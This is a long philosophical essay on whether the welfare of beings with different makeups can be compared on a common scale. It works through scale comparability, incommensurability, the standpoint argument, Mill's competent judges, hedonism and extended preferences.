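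Whether this matters depends on what the doubling represents. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, points out that how good something is for a person is not itself a number, just as a person's height is not a number. Doubling the figures might mean that each setting has become twice as good, or that the same welfare is being measured in units half the size. If the placid being's life has really improved, it makes sense that placid now compares better with adaptable. If only the units have changed, the new comparison is a mistake, like comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres.

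But it is a mistake only if the makeups share a common scale. If each makeup has its own scale, we can choose the units for each separately, and we can't tell who is better off by comparing either 6 or 12 with 7. The original table would then rank the settings separately for each of the three makeups, without ranking the makeups themselves.

To rank makeups by welfare, we therefore need level comparability, which means that we can meaningfully say whether W(x, m) is higher than, lower than or equal to W(y, n), where m and n are different makeups and x and y may be different circumstances. Level comparability is enough for many of the claims we made about the table. If we square every score, the gaps between the scores change but their order does not, so adaptable still wins in both settings, keen still has a better best outcome than placid, and placid still has a better worst outcome than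 keen.

Comparing expected welfare requires more than this. If we square the scores, placid beats keen only when the chance of quiet is greater than about 0.69. To defend the original figure of 0.6, we must also be able to compare gains and losses across makeups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unit comparisons. For example, it must be meaningful to say that a keen being gains 7/3 as much from moving to its better setting as a placid being does from moving to its own. Unit comparisons alone are not enough, because adding 5 to both of placid's scores would leave every gain and loss the same, but placid would then beat adaptable in quiet by 11 to 7.

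We may sometimes be able to compare levels without a full common scale. Suppose that life in the quiet setting were bad for the keen being, with a score of −2, and good for the placid being. It seems obvious that the placid being would be better off, whatever units we used, but this follows only if zero means the same thing for both. Nebel illustrates the danger with temperature and mass. If one object is below the boiling point of water and another is heavier than the standard kilogram, it doesn't follow that the first is cooler than the second is heavy. Welfare at least has a natural candidate for a shared zero, namely a life that is neither good nor bad for the being who lives it. But a shared zero would not help us compare two beings who are both doing well.

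### Do different goods require different scales?

Tomlin thinks makeups can't be ranked by well-being if they differ deeply enough. He argues that a change can be better or worse for someone only if the same fundamental account of well-being applies to them before and after it. If different accounts apply to children and adults, neither are better off than the other. Tomlin imagines Erin, who takes pills that keep her a child in body and mind until she is 55. He accepts the surprising consequence that, on this view, Erin is no worse off for not being an adult. But he suggests that she has had a bad childhood, because a good childhood involves development.

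His reason is that an account of well-being already covers everything that is better or worse for a being. If different accounts apply to two beings, we have nothing further to compare them by. Tomlin replies that it doesn't help to say each should get what is appropriate to its kind, since a child and an adult could both get that.

Tomlin's argument would not apply to every case of relativity of goods. For a perfectionist, the same fundamental account applies to the sociable animal and the solitary one, even if only the first benefits from fellowship. This account might still not rank their makeups. If well-being depends on the proportion of its capacities that a being exercises, then all beings that exercise all their capacities are equally well off. If it also depends on the number and richness of those capacities, some beings at their best could be better off than others at theirs.

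Even if different makeups have different fundamental accounts of well-being, their levels of well-being may still be comparable. The accounts could differ on which facts make a being well off but still assign levels of the same quantity. Similarly, what makes a composer creative is different from what makes a sculptor creative, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a sculptor who only turned out copies. Tomlin could reply that we must have a single account of creativity in mind, even if we cannot state it. If so, someone who believes in different goods for different makeups might also have a single, unstated account of welfare in mind. Either way, a difference in goods does not settle whether welfare is measured on different scales.

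Even if the good were the same for every makeup, that would not settle whether makeups can be ranked. If pleasure is the only basic benefit for every being, a hedonist still has to explain how one being's pleasure compares with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can experience their pleasure only from the inside, which makes comparisons between people harder to justify than if welfare consisted in something more objective.

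A common scale could give every makeup 0 in its worst setting and 1 in its best. But the keen and adaptable makeups would then have identical scores, 0 in the quiet setting and 1 in the eventful one, and the adaptable makeup's lead in both settings would disappear. This method assumes that all makeups are equally good at their best. Saying that two people are equally well off whenever both have what they most want raises a similar problem if one is content with cheap food and the other only with caviar.

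### When neither makeup is better

Even if some comparisons between makeups make sense, others may have no precise answer. Suppose a solitary animal has a comfortable den, a sociable animal has a friendly group, and neither seems better off. If they were exactly equal, making the den slightly drier would put the solitary animal ahead. If the drier den doesn't seem to put it ahead, the two were not exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this the small improvement argument and illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

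Such cases might arise because we don't know enough about the animals to tell which is better off. "Better off" might be vague, as "bald" is, so that it is indeterminate which animal it applies to. The two lives might be incomparable, meaning that there is no positive relation between their values. Or they might be roughly equal, meaning that neither is worse than the other, but a life slightly better than one of them need not be better than the other. Rough equality in this sense does not imply that the difference between the lives is small or that the choice between them is unimportant. Derek Parfit thought that the imprecision in such comparisons would remain even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague.

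Ruth Chang, who calls a similar relation "parity", argues against incomparability. She starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, beginning with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that one such small difference could not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The same argument applies to our animals if we make the sociable animal's life gradually worse, by taking away a little food at a time, until it is clearly worse than the solitary animal's.

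Critics reject the step from one member of the series to the next, since many small differences might add up until, at some perhaps vague point, the cases can no longer be compared. But they can still accept the comparison at the end of the series. A starving sociable animal is worse off than a comfortable solitary one, and anyone who accepts this accepts some comparisons of welfare levels between makeups, even if they think many others have no answer.

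A partial ranking of this kind can be quite informative. Suppose there is no exact exchange rate between placid's scale and the others, but it would be acceptable to multiply placid's original scores by anything from 0.8 to 1.1. Adaptable would still win in quiet, with 7 against placid's 4.8 to 6.6, and in the eventful setting, where placid would score at most 3.3. Placid would have a higher expected welfare than keen at every acceptable rate if the chance of quiet were above about 0.70, and a lower one at every acceptable rate if it were below about 0.55. The answer would depend on the rate only between those figures.

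We can also make some choices without a complete ranking. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice is justified if no available alternative is better. If placid and keen were the only makeups available and neither was better, we could reasonably choose either. If adaptable were available too, and we knew the being would live in one of our two settings, its welfare would not justify choosing placid or keen.

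Repeated choices need more care. Suppose someone trades a placid life for a keen one that is slightly worse than the keen life they could have had at first, and later trades that for a placid life slightly worse than their original one. Each new life might be roughly equal to the one before, so no single exchange seems to be a mistake. But the person ends up worse off, and they can see this by comparing the two placid lives, without comparing placid lives with keen ones.

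## Is there a judge or a measure that does not belong to one makeup?

We compared placid, keen and adaptable beings by scoring their lives, without asking who would assign the scores. Any real judge has a makeup too, and might mark down the lives of beings with a different one. A keen judge, for example, might find the placid life dull.

This worry leads to the standpoint argument. Only a being with a makeup can rank makeups, and it has to judge by standards that come from its own makeup. So no ranking is neutral, and every ranking is true only relative to the makeup of the being who made it. If this conclusion, relativity of standards, is correct, level comparability fails.

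### The man, the loach and the monkey

A version of this argument appears in *Discussion on Making All Things Equal*, the second chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic named after a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC. When a character called Wang Ni is asked whether he knows what all things agree is right, he responds with questions. A man who sleeps in a damp place wakes with an aching back and ends up half paralysed, but does this happen to a loach, a fish that lives on muddy riverbeds? A man in a treetop shakes with fright, but does a monkey? Which of the three knows the proper place to live? Deer eat grass, and hawks relish mice. Men think Lady Li is a great beauty, but fish would dive to the bottom if they saw her. Wang Ni finds right and wrong hopelessly tangled and doesn't see how he could know anything about them.

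His first two examples don't establish relativity of standards. We understand why the damp is bad for the man because we know what pain and paralysis are, and we could also tell that a loach on a dry mat was in trouble. The man, the monkey and the loach need different homes, but perhaps for the same kinds of reason, which would be only relativity of causes. The example of beauty is harder to explain this way, since the fish and the men don't seem to want the same thing. But Wang Ni never says that each creature is right by its own standards. When his questioner asks whether he at least knows that he doesn't know, he replies, "How would I know that?" He is a sceptic, and a sceptic can allow that one ranking is correct even if nobody can tell which.

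Later in the chapter, another character asks who could settle a dispute between two people. Someone who already agrees with one of them can't decide fairly, and neither can someone who agrees or disagrees with both. Similarly, a placid being and a keen one could not settle their dispute by calling in a third, because the third would judge by its own tastes.

### Are humans superior only by human standards?

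In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981; in Attfield's anthology *The Ethics of the Environment*, 2008), the philosopher Paul Taylor uses the standpoint argument against the belief that humans are superior to other species. Rational thought, aesthetic creativity and moral freedom are supposed to make humans superior, but other species have capacities that humans lack, such as the cheetah's speed and the eagle's eyesight. If someone replies that the human capacities are more valuable, Taylor asks to whom. They are valuable to humans, but anyone who takes the human good as the standard has assumed what they were trying to prove. By the standard of the cheetah's good, speed matters more, since a cheetah that ran as slowly as a human would not survive. A human may be better at mathematics and a monkey better at climbing, but we care more about mathematics because of our own idea of a civilised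 life.

One could try to block this argument by defining "valuable" as "valuable to humans". In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley object that this definition makes a substantive claim rather than just abbreviating a phrase. People can reject that claim because they already understand the word "value" without the restriction to humans.

Taylor distinguishes a being's merits from its inherent worth, which does not depend on them. Taylor compares the belief that humans have more inherent worth than other living things to hereditary aristocracy, which ranked nobles above commoners by birth rather than merit. Taylor concludes that all living things have the same inherent worth.

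Schmidtz (1998), in *Are All Species Equal?*, objects that this doesn't follow. If humans are not superior to other species, they might be inferior or, more plausibly, not comparable at all. And if species are comparable, it would be a fluke if they were all exactly equal. Schmidtz also thinks that species equality has unacceptable implications, such as that killing a cow is no worse than killing a potato. Every living thing may have a good of its own, as Taylor says, and this may matter morally, but so may other properties. Chimpanzees and cheetahs differ in speed only by degree, but a chimpanzee can feel and a tree can't, which looks like a difference in kind.

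Neither Taylor nor Schmidtz is mainly discussing welfare. Speed is good for the cheetah and mathematics may be good for the mathematician, but this doesn't tell us which of them has the better life. Taylor's argument shows that we can't rank a monkey's life below ours just because monkeys are bad at mathematics, but it doesn't show that every standard is as parochial as that one. Schmidtz's reply also applies to makeups. Giving up the belief that one's own makeup is best doesn't show that all makeups are equally good to have, or that we can't compare them.

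### What follows from having a standpoint?

Bernard Williams (1995), in *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, distinguishes between whose questions we are asking and whose interests the answers take into account. Questions about conservation are human questions, because on this planet only humans can discuss them, and the answers must draw on values that humans can make part of their lives. But the answers need not favour humans. Williams points out that people who mind the loss of some part of nature mind the loss itself, not just their awareness of it, so a guarantee that nobody would ever find out would not console them. O'Neill (1997), in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, similarly accepts that all ethical reasoning is human-centred because it is addressed to agents, but thinks its starting points differ in how far they favour the human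 species.

A judgement can come from a human standpoint without being about human interests or being true only for humans. People measure how fast animals run because people are interested in speed, and they use clocks and units that people invented. But cheetahs run faster than humans no matter who does the measuring.

The standpoint argument is itself a human judgement about makeups. If human judgements were true only for humans because humans made them, the argument's conclusion would also be true only for humans, and beings with other makeups could ignore it. A relativist might answer that the argument applies to judgements of value and not to judgements of fact. But humans make both kinds from a human standpoint, so the standpoint can't explain why only value judgements would be relative. The relativist needs a further reason to think that there are no facts about welfare for our judgements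 to get right.

The argument still gives us a good reason to be careful. Humans tend to rank thought and friendship highest, and humans are unusually good at both. They might well have ranked them highest even if that were a mistake. Their rankings could all be correct, but we would want some way to check them. We could look for a judge who has had more than one makeup, or for a measure that doesn't depend on the judge's makeup.

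### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill looked for judges who had experienced both of the pleasures being compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he inherited from his father, James Mill, and from Jeremy Bentham the view that happiness consists in pleasure. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he added that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and proposed a test. One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. It is higher in quality if they would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other.

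Mill thought that people who know both kinds of pleasure clearly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. He said few would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. He concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. If the fool or the pig disagrees, he wrote, it is because "they only know their own side of the question".

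The test works best within a single makeup. Someone who enjoys both poetry and card games can say which they would rather give up. But nobody has been both Socrates and a pig. Socrates has enjoyed eating and lying in the sun with human senses and human worries, and these pleasures may be quite different for the pig.

Suppose a magician turned Socrates into a pig for a year and then turned him back. As a pig, he could not compare the two lives. Afterwards he could, but he would remember the trough with human tastes, and might feel a disgust that he never felt at the time. In a similar case in the *Zhuangzi*, Lady Li wept until her collar was soaked when the state of Jin took her captive. Later, after living in the ruler's palace and eating his delicious food, she wondered why she had wept. She may have discovered that the palace was better than she had feared, or she may have acquired the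 tastes of someone who lives in a palace. Even though she has experienced both lives, we can't tell from her verdict which happened.

We could partly correct for this by asking both people who had gone from placid to keen and people who had gone from keen to placid. If each group preferred its current temperament, their current tastes would probably explain their answers. If both groups preferred being keen, their current tastes could not be the whole explanation. This might help us compare two human temperaments, but it would not help with the pig, because a human who had become a pig could no longer compare the two lives.

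Mill also has to explain why some people who know the higher pleasures choose the lower ones. He says that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily if people don't use it, and that these people had already lost it. This may be true of some of them, but a defender of the pig could disqualify Mill's judges in the same way. A philosopher who finds a mud bath boring may have lost the capacity to enjoy mud. Mill's judges also may not be comparing pleasures, since Mill thinks their sense of dignity best explains why they are unwilling to sink to a lower kind of life. Their sense of dignity gives them a reason not to want to become pigs, but it doesn't show that the pig's life lacks anything from the pig's point of view.

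These problems matter less if the judges' preferences are only evidence that one life is better, because we can then give them some weight, allow for bias and look for other evidence. If the preferences are what makes the life better, there is nothing to check them against, and the choice of judges determines the ranking.

In *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Anderson (1993) tries to reach Mill's verdict without judges. Anderson divides goods into those that go with life and growth, such as health, those that go with an animal nature, such as bodily pleasure, and those that go with a cognitive nature, such as knowledge. Trees can have the first kind, pigs the first two, and humans all three. Socrates is therefore "the Swine-Plus", and we can rank him above the pig without deciding whether knowledge is a higher good than pleasure. Anderson grants that we learn about these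 goods from our own case, but argues that this doesn't make them human inventions, since health is the same thing in a tree as in a person.

It is hard to decide what goes on the list. If every capacity brought a good of its own, a flying fish would be superior to a herring because it can fly. Anderson replies that only some capacities bring goods, and that we can identify them partly through biology and partly through what we know of our own good. But biology can show that a pig has a better nose than Socrates without showing whether using it is a good that he lacks. If it is, Socrates does not simply have all the pig's goods and more. And a being that could have more goods may not actually have them. Anderson accepts that a healthy pig might be better off than a Socrates in intense pain that only death would relieve.

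### Is pain bad in every makeup?

In admitting that exception, Anderson relies on a standard that seems to have little to do with being human. Agony is bad for Socrates and for the pig, and it doesn't seem to matter which of them is judging. If felt pleasure is good and felt suffering is bad in every makeup, they might provide a measure that doesn't belong to any one makeup.

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that pain is universally bad. People in severe pain want it to stop, and not because the pain is their own. Nagel thinks someone who lost all conception of himself as distinct from other people could still tell immediately that his pain was bad.

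Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, starts from a suspicion that nothing is really good or bad. Physics can describe the movements of particles without mentioning value, and none of these movements seems better in itself than another. Rachels replies that severe pain gives the person who feels it evidence that it is bad in some way. On his view, the badness is intrinsic: it depends only on what the experience is like in itself, so exactly similar pains in a pig and a philosopher would be equally bad, however different the two were in other ways. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette goes further in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), arguing that goodness and badness are themselves felt qualities of experience and that we get our concepts of them from feeling them.

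Sharon Street denies that anything has value independently of the attitudes of beings who value things. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. Suppose there are also truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes. If evolution had nothing to do with these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. If we evolved to detect them, that should help explain why our ancestors survived. But it seems enough to say that animals that hated injury avoided it and so left more offspring, without adding that they had correctly noticed that injury was bad.

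Pain looks like an exception because its badness seems so obvious. Street responds that a sensation counts as pain partly because the creature feeling it takes it as a reason to do whatever would stop it. If we imagine the sensation without this reaction, it is no longer obviously bad. A realist can insist that the creature reacts this way because the pain feels bad. A person in agony is certain that something is wrong, but this certainty doesn't settle the dispute because it fits both accounts.

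Some philosophers similarly hold that an experience is unpleasant only because the person having it dislikes it. Their main evidence is that unpleasant experiences feel so different from one another. People dislike nausea, itching and grief, but it is hard to find a single feeling that all three share. The same sensation, such as the burn of a chilli, also seems to please some people and bother others. Rachels rejects this view and argues that experiences are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. It seems more natural to say that we dislike nausea because it is unpleasant than the reverse.

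This dispute matters less for ranking makeups than it might seem. Suppose the burn of a chilli is bad only for diners who dislike it. Then whether it is bad for a diner depends on that diner's makeup, not on the judge's. A chilli lover who said that a suffering guest was enjoying the meal would be wrong. The standpoint argument works only if the judge's attitudes matter, and under the dislike theory they do not.

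On Street's view, the judge's attitudes still matter, because whether someone has a reason to do anything about the guest's suffering depends on that person's own attitudes. A being who cared nothing for others could agree that the guest was suffering and coherently see no reason to help. If Street is right, there might be a true ranking of makeups by how their bearers feel, and some beings might have no reason to take notice of it. This would be a problem for an ethics meant to guide every kind of being, including any programme for raising happiness, but it would not make the ranking false.

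Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, combines attitudes and feelings. He holds that the attitudes that make things good or bad for us are dispositions to take pleasure or displeasure in them. He imagines two violinists playing at a party, both of whom would prefer the guests to listen. Newbie would be thrilled to have the guests' attention but expects to be ignored. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. On his view, the guests' listening is very good for Newbie and makes little or no difference to Diva, while their not listening is very bad for Diva and makes little or no difference to Newbie. The violinists are so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether the guests are listening, but Pallies thinks the guests' attention matters to their welfare anyway.

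Pallies uses the example to show that the attitudes that make things good for us are different from those that make things bad for us. The example also lets us rank two temperaments. Whether or not the guests listen, Newbie does better than Diva in this respect, although they want the same thing. We can say this without deciding whether it is nobler to be humble or proud, but we have to assume that Newbie's delight and Diva's misery are good and bad on the same scale, with the same zero. This seems reasonable for two human violinists. It is much less clear how to compare either of them with a pig, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the welfare ranges of different species.

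### Haydn and the oyster

If we could overcome that problem and measure every being's pleasure and pain on one scale, would a life with a greater balance of pleasure over pain always be better? Crisp (1997), in his *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*, tests this idea by imagining a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers the soul a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, popular and cheerful, and will die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild bodily pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

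If only total pleasure counts, the soul should accept the oyster's life, provided it lasts long enough. Suppose Haydn's life contains 100 units of pleasure a year, or 7,700 units in all, and the oyster's contains one unit a year. The oyster's total matches Haydn's after 7,700 years and then exceeds it. If the oyster's pleasure were a hundred times weaker, this would take 770,000 years. Yet most people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted.

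Using the average instead of the total would put Haydn ahead for good, but it would also put a single glorious day ahead of Haydn's whole life. Adding other goods to Haydn's side, such as friendship and achievement, would not be enough if some amount of pleasure could make up for each of them, since the oyster would only need more time. We could also say that each extra century of mild pleasure adds less than the one before. If the first century added 100 units and each later one added half as much as the last, the total would never reach 200. That would keep Haydn ahead, but it is hard to see why the oyster's pleasure should lose value this way, since the oyster doesn't get bored and its ten-thousandth year feels just like its first.

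Mill can say that Haydn's pleasures are of a higher quality, so that no quantity of the oyster's could make up for them. This fits the usual verdict that Haydn's life is better, but it is hard to maintain over a series of small steps. We can imagine a life slightly less enjoyable than Haydn's but twice as long, then one slightly less enjoyable than that and twice as long again, until we reach the oyster's. Each life seems better than the one before it. If so, and if "better than" is transitive, the last life is better than the first, so the oyster's life is better than Haydn's. To avoid this conclusion, Mill would have to find a step at which a small loss of enjoyment outweighs any gain in length.

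Rachels rejects the distinction between higher and lower pleasures. He argues, partly from cases of long-lasting pain, that "better than" is not transitive when we compare experiences by how pleasant they are. If he is right, we could accept every step in the series and still prefer Haydn's life to the oyster's. But we would have to give up ranking every life on a single scale of pleasure, because any such scale would make "better than" transitive.

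Perhaps the oyster's life really is better and we can't appreciate this. We are bad at imagining very long periods of time, and when we picture the oyster's life we may be picturing our own boredom. Our tastes are also much closer to Haydn's than to an oyster's. The soul is supposed to be free of such tastes, since it has not yet received a makeup. But if it has no tastes at all, it is unclear why it asks for Haydn's life before the angel says how long the oyster's will last. It may be judging that Haydn's life contains more of what is good for anyone, or Crisp's readers may be attributing their own preferences to it.

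## Can preferences settle which makeup is better to have?

The soul choosing between Haydn's life and the oyster's will receive a makeup along with the life, so it has to compare combinations of the two. Economists call such preferences extended preferences. They rank combinations of circumstances and personal characteristics, including preferences. People on earth have extended preferences too. Someone might prefer being a contented gardener to being a driven surgeon, taking into account the gardener's temperament as well as the work. If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could use them to rank makeups, and nobody could object that the ranking reflected the preferences of only one makeup.

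John Harsanyi, Kenneth Arrow and Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that everyone's extended preferences must be the same. They were responding to a problem for ordinalism. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) describes ordinalism as two principles: one option is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, and we can learn about her welfare only from preferences. Most ordinalists concluded that we cannot compare one person's welfare with another's, because each person's preferences show only how her own options compare for her. Harsanyi, Arrow and Kolm hoped that extended preferences would make such comparisons possible.

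### Putting the cause of a taste inside the package

Suppose two people disagree about whether a bottle of good wine is worth having, because only one of them has the palate for it. Arrow proposed counting the ability to enjoy and discriminate as a good, alongside the wine. The two people might then agree that wine with the palate is better than wine without it. Kolm turned this idea into a general method. If two people's preferences differ, something must cause the difference, and we can include that cause in the description of what they are choosing between. Kolm thought that once we have included every such cause, their preferences must be identical.

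Harsanyi worked out the argument in most detail. He assumed that psychological laws determine a person's preferences from her genes, upbringing and circumstances. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would therefore have the same preferences, so a single function could in principle derive every person's preferences from their causes. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate his conclusion with two people who rank packages of a life and a taste differently. One prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and the other prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi would say that these descriptions are incomplete, and that both people would rank the packages in the same way if we added the causes that produce each taste.

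### Broome's objection

Broome thinks this argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose that a person cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she gets older. Let c be the amount of comfort in her life, e the amount of excitement and t her age. We might represent her preferences like this:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

At 25 she gives excitement three times the weight of comfort, and at 75 she does the opposite. But we could represent the same preferences by another function:

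V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

V is U multiplied by 100/t. At any given age, this multiplies all her scores by the same positive number, so U and V rank combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order of preference.

Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and ages from 25 to 50. With natural logarithms, U rises from about 3.79 to 3.89, while V falls from about 15.16 to 7.78. U rises with t whenever c exceeds e, and V falls with t whenever e exceeds 1. If the rise in U meant that being older was better for her, the fall in V would mean it was worse. Switching from U to V changes the numbers but not the facts they represent, just as doubling the placid being's scores did. Her preferences are about comfort and excitement. Her age helps to explain them, but she may have no preference about her age.

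The mistake is easier to make when people do have preferences about the cause. Broome imagines that comfort is addictive, so that the weight a person gives to comfort depends on how much of it she already has. We can represent this by replacing t with her actual amount of comfort. Someone who has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement then prefers her life to one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, while someone living the more exciting life prefers that one. Scoring each life with the preferences of the person living it doesn't settle which is better, because the result depends on whether we use U or V, and nothing about the two people determines which function to use. Both lives score about 3.93 if we use U, but if we use V, the comfortable life scores 6.55 and the exciting one 9.83.

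Harsanyi's function has the same limitation. It is universal because it gives anyone's preferences once we specify the causes acting on them, but it gives a different ranking for each set of causes. Similarly, a table showing which side of the road people drive on in each country is correct everywhere, even though people don't all drive on the same side.

Broome offers himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics and the conditions that British academics put up with, than a financial adviser with an adviser's characteristics and conditions. He expects that a financial adviser would prefer the reverse. Broome knows that he would not value knowledge as he does now if he were an adviser, but he prefers the academic's package because he values knowledge now. However much he thinks about what caused the adviser's tastes, his preference still depends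 on whatever caused his own.

### If I were you, would anything of me be left?

Broome finds another argument mixed in with the causal one. If I had all of your characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left. So living in your circumstances with your characteristics would be exactly as good for me, or for anyone else, as it is for you. If everyone prefers what would be better for them, everyone must therefore have the same extended preferences.

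Broome accepts every step of this reasoning but the last, which assumes that people prefer what would be better for them. Some philosophers think that getting what you prefer is good for you because you prefer it. But if that were true of extended preferences, my preferring the academic's package would make academics better off than financial advisers, which it can hardly do. Alternatively, preferences might just be a good guide to what is better. They are a good guide only when people are rational and well informed, so the argument could show at most that such people agree.

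Broome doubts even this. He and the adviser weigh knowledge and an opulent life differently, and neither seems to be irrational or to have missed a fact. He is sure that some lives are better than others, but he doubts that every pair of lives has an objective ranking, and he suspects that the economists were assuming that a good life consists in a single thing, such as happiness. If a good life consists only in happiness, then either Broome or the adviser has misjudged which package contains more of it, or cares about something other than welfare. A hedonist could accept this, but would then be ranking the packages by happiness and using preferences only as evidence of it. Broome (1998) concludes in *Extended preferences* that ordinalism is incompatible with comparing different people's welfare, and that this is a reason to reject ordinalism.

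### The artist who might become a banker

People's preferences do sometimes change as much as Broome's would if he became a financial adviser. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve asks whether such a person can use her preferences to judge which change would be better. He distinguishes limited preferences, which rank a person's situations on the assumption that her values and tastes stay the same, from extended preferences, which rank packages of situations, values and tastes. Two hedonists might have different limited preferences, because one enjoys music and the other enjoys food, but the same extended preferences, because both rank every package by how much pleasure it contains. Two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes might have the same limited preferences but different extended ones, because only one of them would gladly exchange the taste for food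 for a taste for music.

Paul is a struggling artist who could go to art school and remain one, or go to business school, acquire a banker's preferences and succeed as a banker. Voorhoeve measures how well each package of a life and preferences satisfies Paul's present extended preferences. The package Paul considers worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences, scores 0, and the one he considers best, being a successful artist with an artist's preferences, scores 1. Any other package is compared with a gamble between the best and the worst. Its score is the probability of the best at which Paul would be indifferent between the gamble and having the package for certain. He would exchange his present life for such a gamble only if he had more than an 80% chance of the best, so his present life scores 0.8. He gives the successful banker's life, with a banker's preferences, only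 0.3. But if he went to business school, he would come to see that life as the best possible and rate it at 1. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerces or manipulates him into changing his mind.

We could judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it. The artist's life then gets 0.8 and the banker's gets 1, so business school would make him better off. But these numbers come from different scales, so comparing them assumes that the best life by a banker's standards is as good as the best by an artist's. Even if we grant that assumption, the 0.3 that Paul gives the banker's life as an artist doesn't affect the result. The result would be the same if he rated that life at 0.01 or dreaded it more than anything.

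Voorhoeve thinks this overlooks an important fact, that people care about which preferences they have. Someone committed to ending poverty wants to stay committed, and a loving partner takes steps to stay in love. If we judge by later preferences, helping Paul keep his love of art is worth less to him than giving him tastes that are easier to satisfy. This would be a serious flaw in any guide to engineering people's preferences.

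We could instead judge both lives by Paul's present preferences. The artist's life then scores higher, 0.8 to 0.3, so business school would make him worse off. But suppose he goes anyway, and years later someone offers to turn him back into a struggling artist. By his original preferences, accepting would improve his life. Paul now thinks it would ruin his life, and we would be overruling him on the basis of values he no longer holds.

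One compromise would be to average his preferences, weighting each set by how long he holds it. Suppose he had an artist's preferences for thirty years and has had a banker's for ten. If his life as a successful banker scores 0.3 by the artist's preferences and 1 by the banker's, its average score is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.475. He would be doing rather badly in a life that he considers perfect. Voorhoeve points out that evening classes in art appreciation might then improve his welfare even if he saw no value in them. Averaging makes his past preferences count toward his present welfare and still gives him only partial control over his future preferences.

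Some changes of taste do not raise this difficulty. If a hedonist stops liking fish and starts liking steak, we can compare her options before and after by the pleasure they give her, as she would herself. Paul's case is harder because he changes his mind about what makes a package worth having.

### Goods that people with different values recognise

Voorhoeve suggests that we use a list of goods instead of measuring how well people satisfy their preferences. The list would contain goods that people with very different values recognise as important, such as health, leisure, wealth, developing one's capacities, job satisfaction, success in one's main projects, and the life one wants with family and friends. It would also include whatever helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have. The artist and the banker could both succeed in their main projects, the artist by painting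 and the banker by trading.

People usually object that such lists, which apply the same goods and weights to everyone, cannot do justice to each person's view of her own welfare. Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on preferences can fully do so either, since Paul has one view now and may have another later. Respecting what people with different values have in common may be the most we can do.

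Voorhoeve is looking for a public standard that citizens with different values could all accept as a matter of justice. This is a more modest aim than finding out which makeup is better to have, since people might agree on a set of weights as a fair compromise even if nobody believed those weights were correct. The list also depends on who has to recognise the goods. A solitary animal has no use for a life with family and friends, so the list would be very short if every sort of being had to recognise each item. Still, it could be useful for comparing lives that differ greatly. If Paul had poor health, no leisure and no success as an artist, but would have good health, leisure and success as a banker, banking would rank higher whatever the exact weights, provided he lost nothing else on the list.

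### When people would prefer whatever they did not choose

Paul would at least approve of either choice once he had made it. Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, considers someone who would disapprove of either. This person is thinking of getting married, and knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. Bykvist argues that we risk an inconsistency if we believe both that people's desires settle what is good for them and that people are required to prefer whichever option would benefit them more.

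Suppose you would prefer being single if you married, and prefer being married if you stayed single. If marriage would be better for you, you ought to prefer it, but you won't if you marry. If staying single would be better, you ought to prefer that, but you won't if you stay single. If the two would be equally good, you ought to be indifferent, but you never will be. So any stable ranking of the two lives conflicts with a preference you would have in at least one of them, even though your preferences were supposed to determine the ranking.

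One could avoid the inconsistency by denying that people must prefer what is better for them. A married person could then be better off married while wishing to be single, perhaps because that wish would be weaker than the single person's wish to marry. But this assumes that we can compare the strength of the two wishes, and how strongly someone wants something is not the same as which of two lives they prefer. The same reply could be made in Paul's case, with the same problems.

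Desires can also cause trouble by changing within one life. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, discusses the complaint that desire theories give the wrong value to fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in a desire's strength. Mariqueo-Russell finds a simple form of concurrentism, among other theories, inadequate. Concurrentism is the view that getting what you want benefits you while you want it. If Paul's desire to be a banker lasted only a week, it would seem wrong to treat it like one he had held for thirty years. But giving long-standing desires more weight brings back the problem of the evening classes, since Paul's old love of art would still count after he had lost it.

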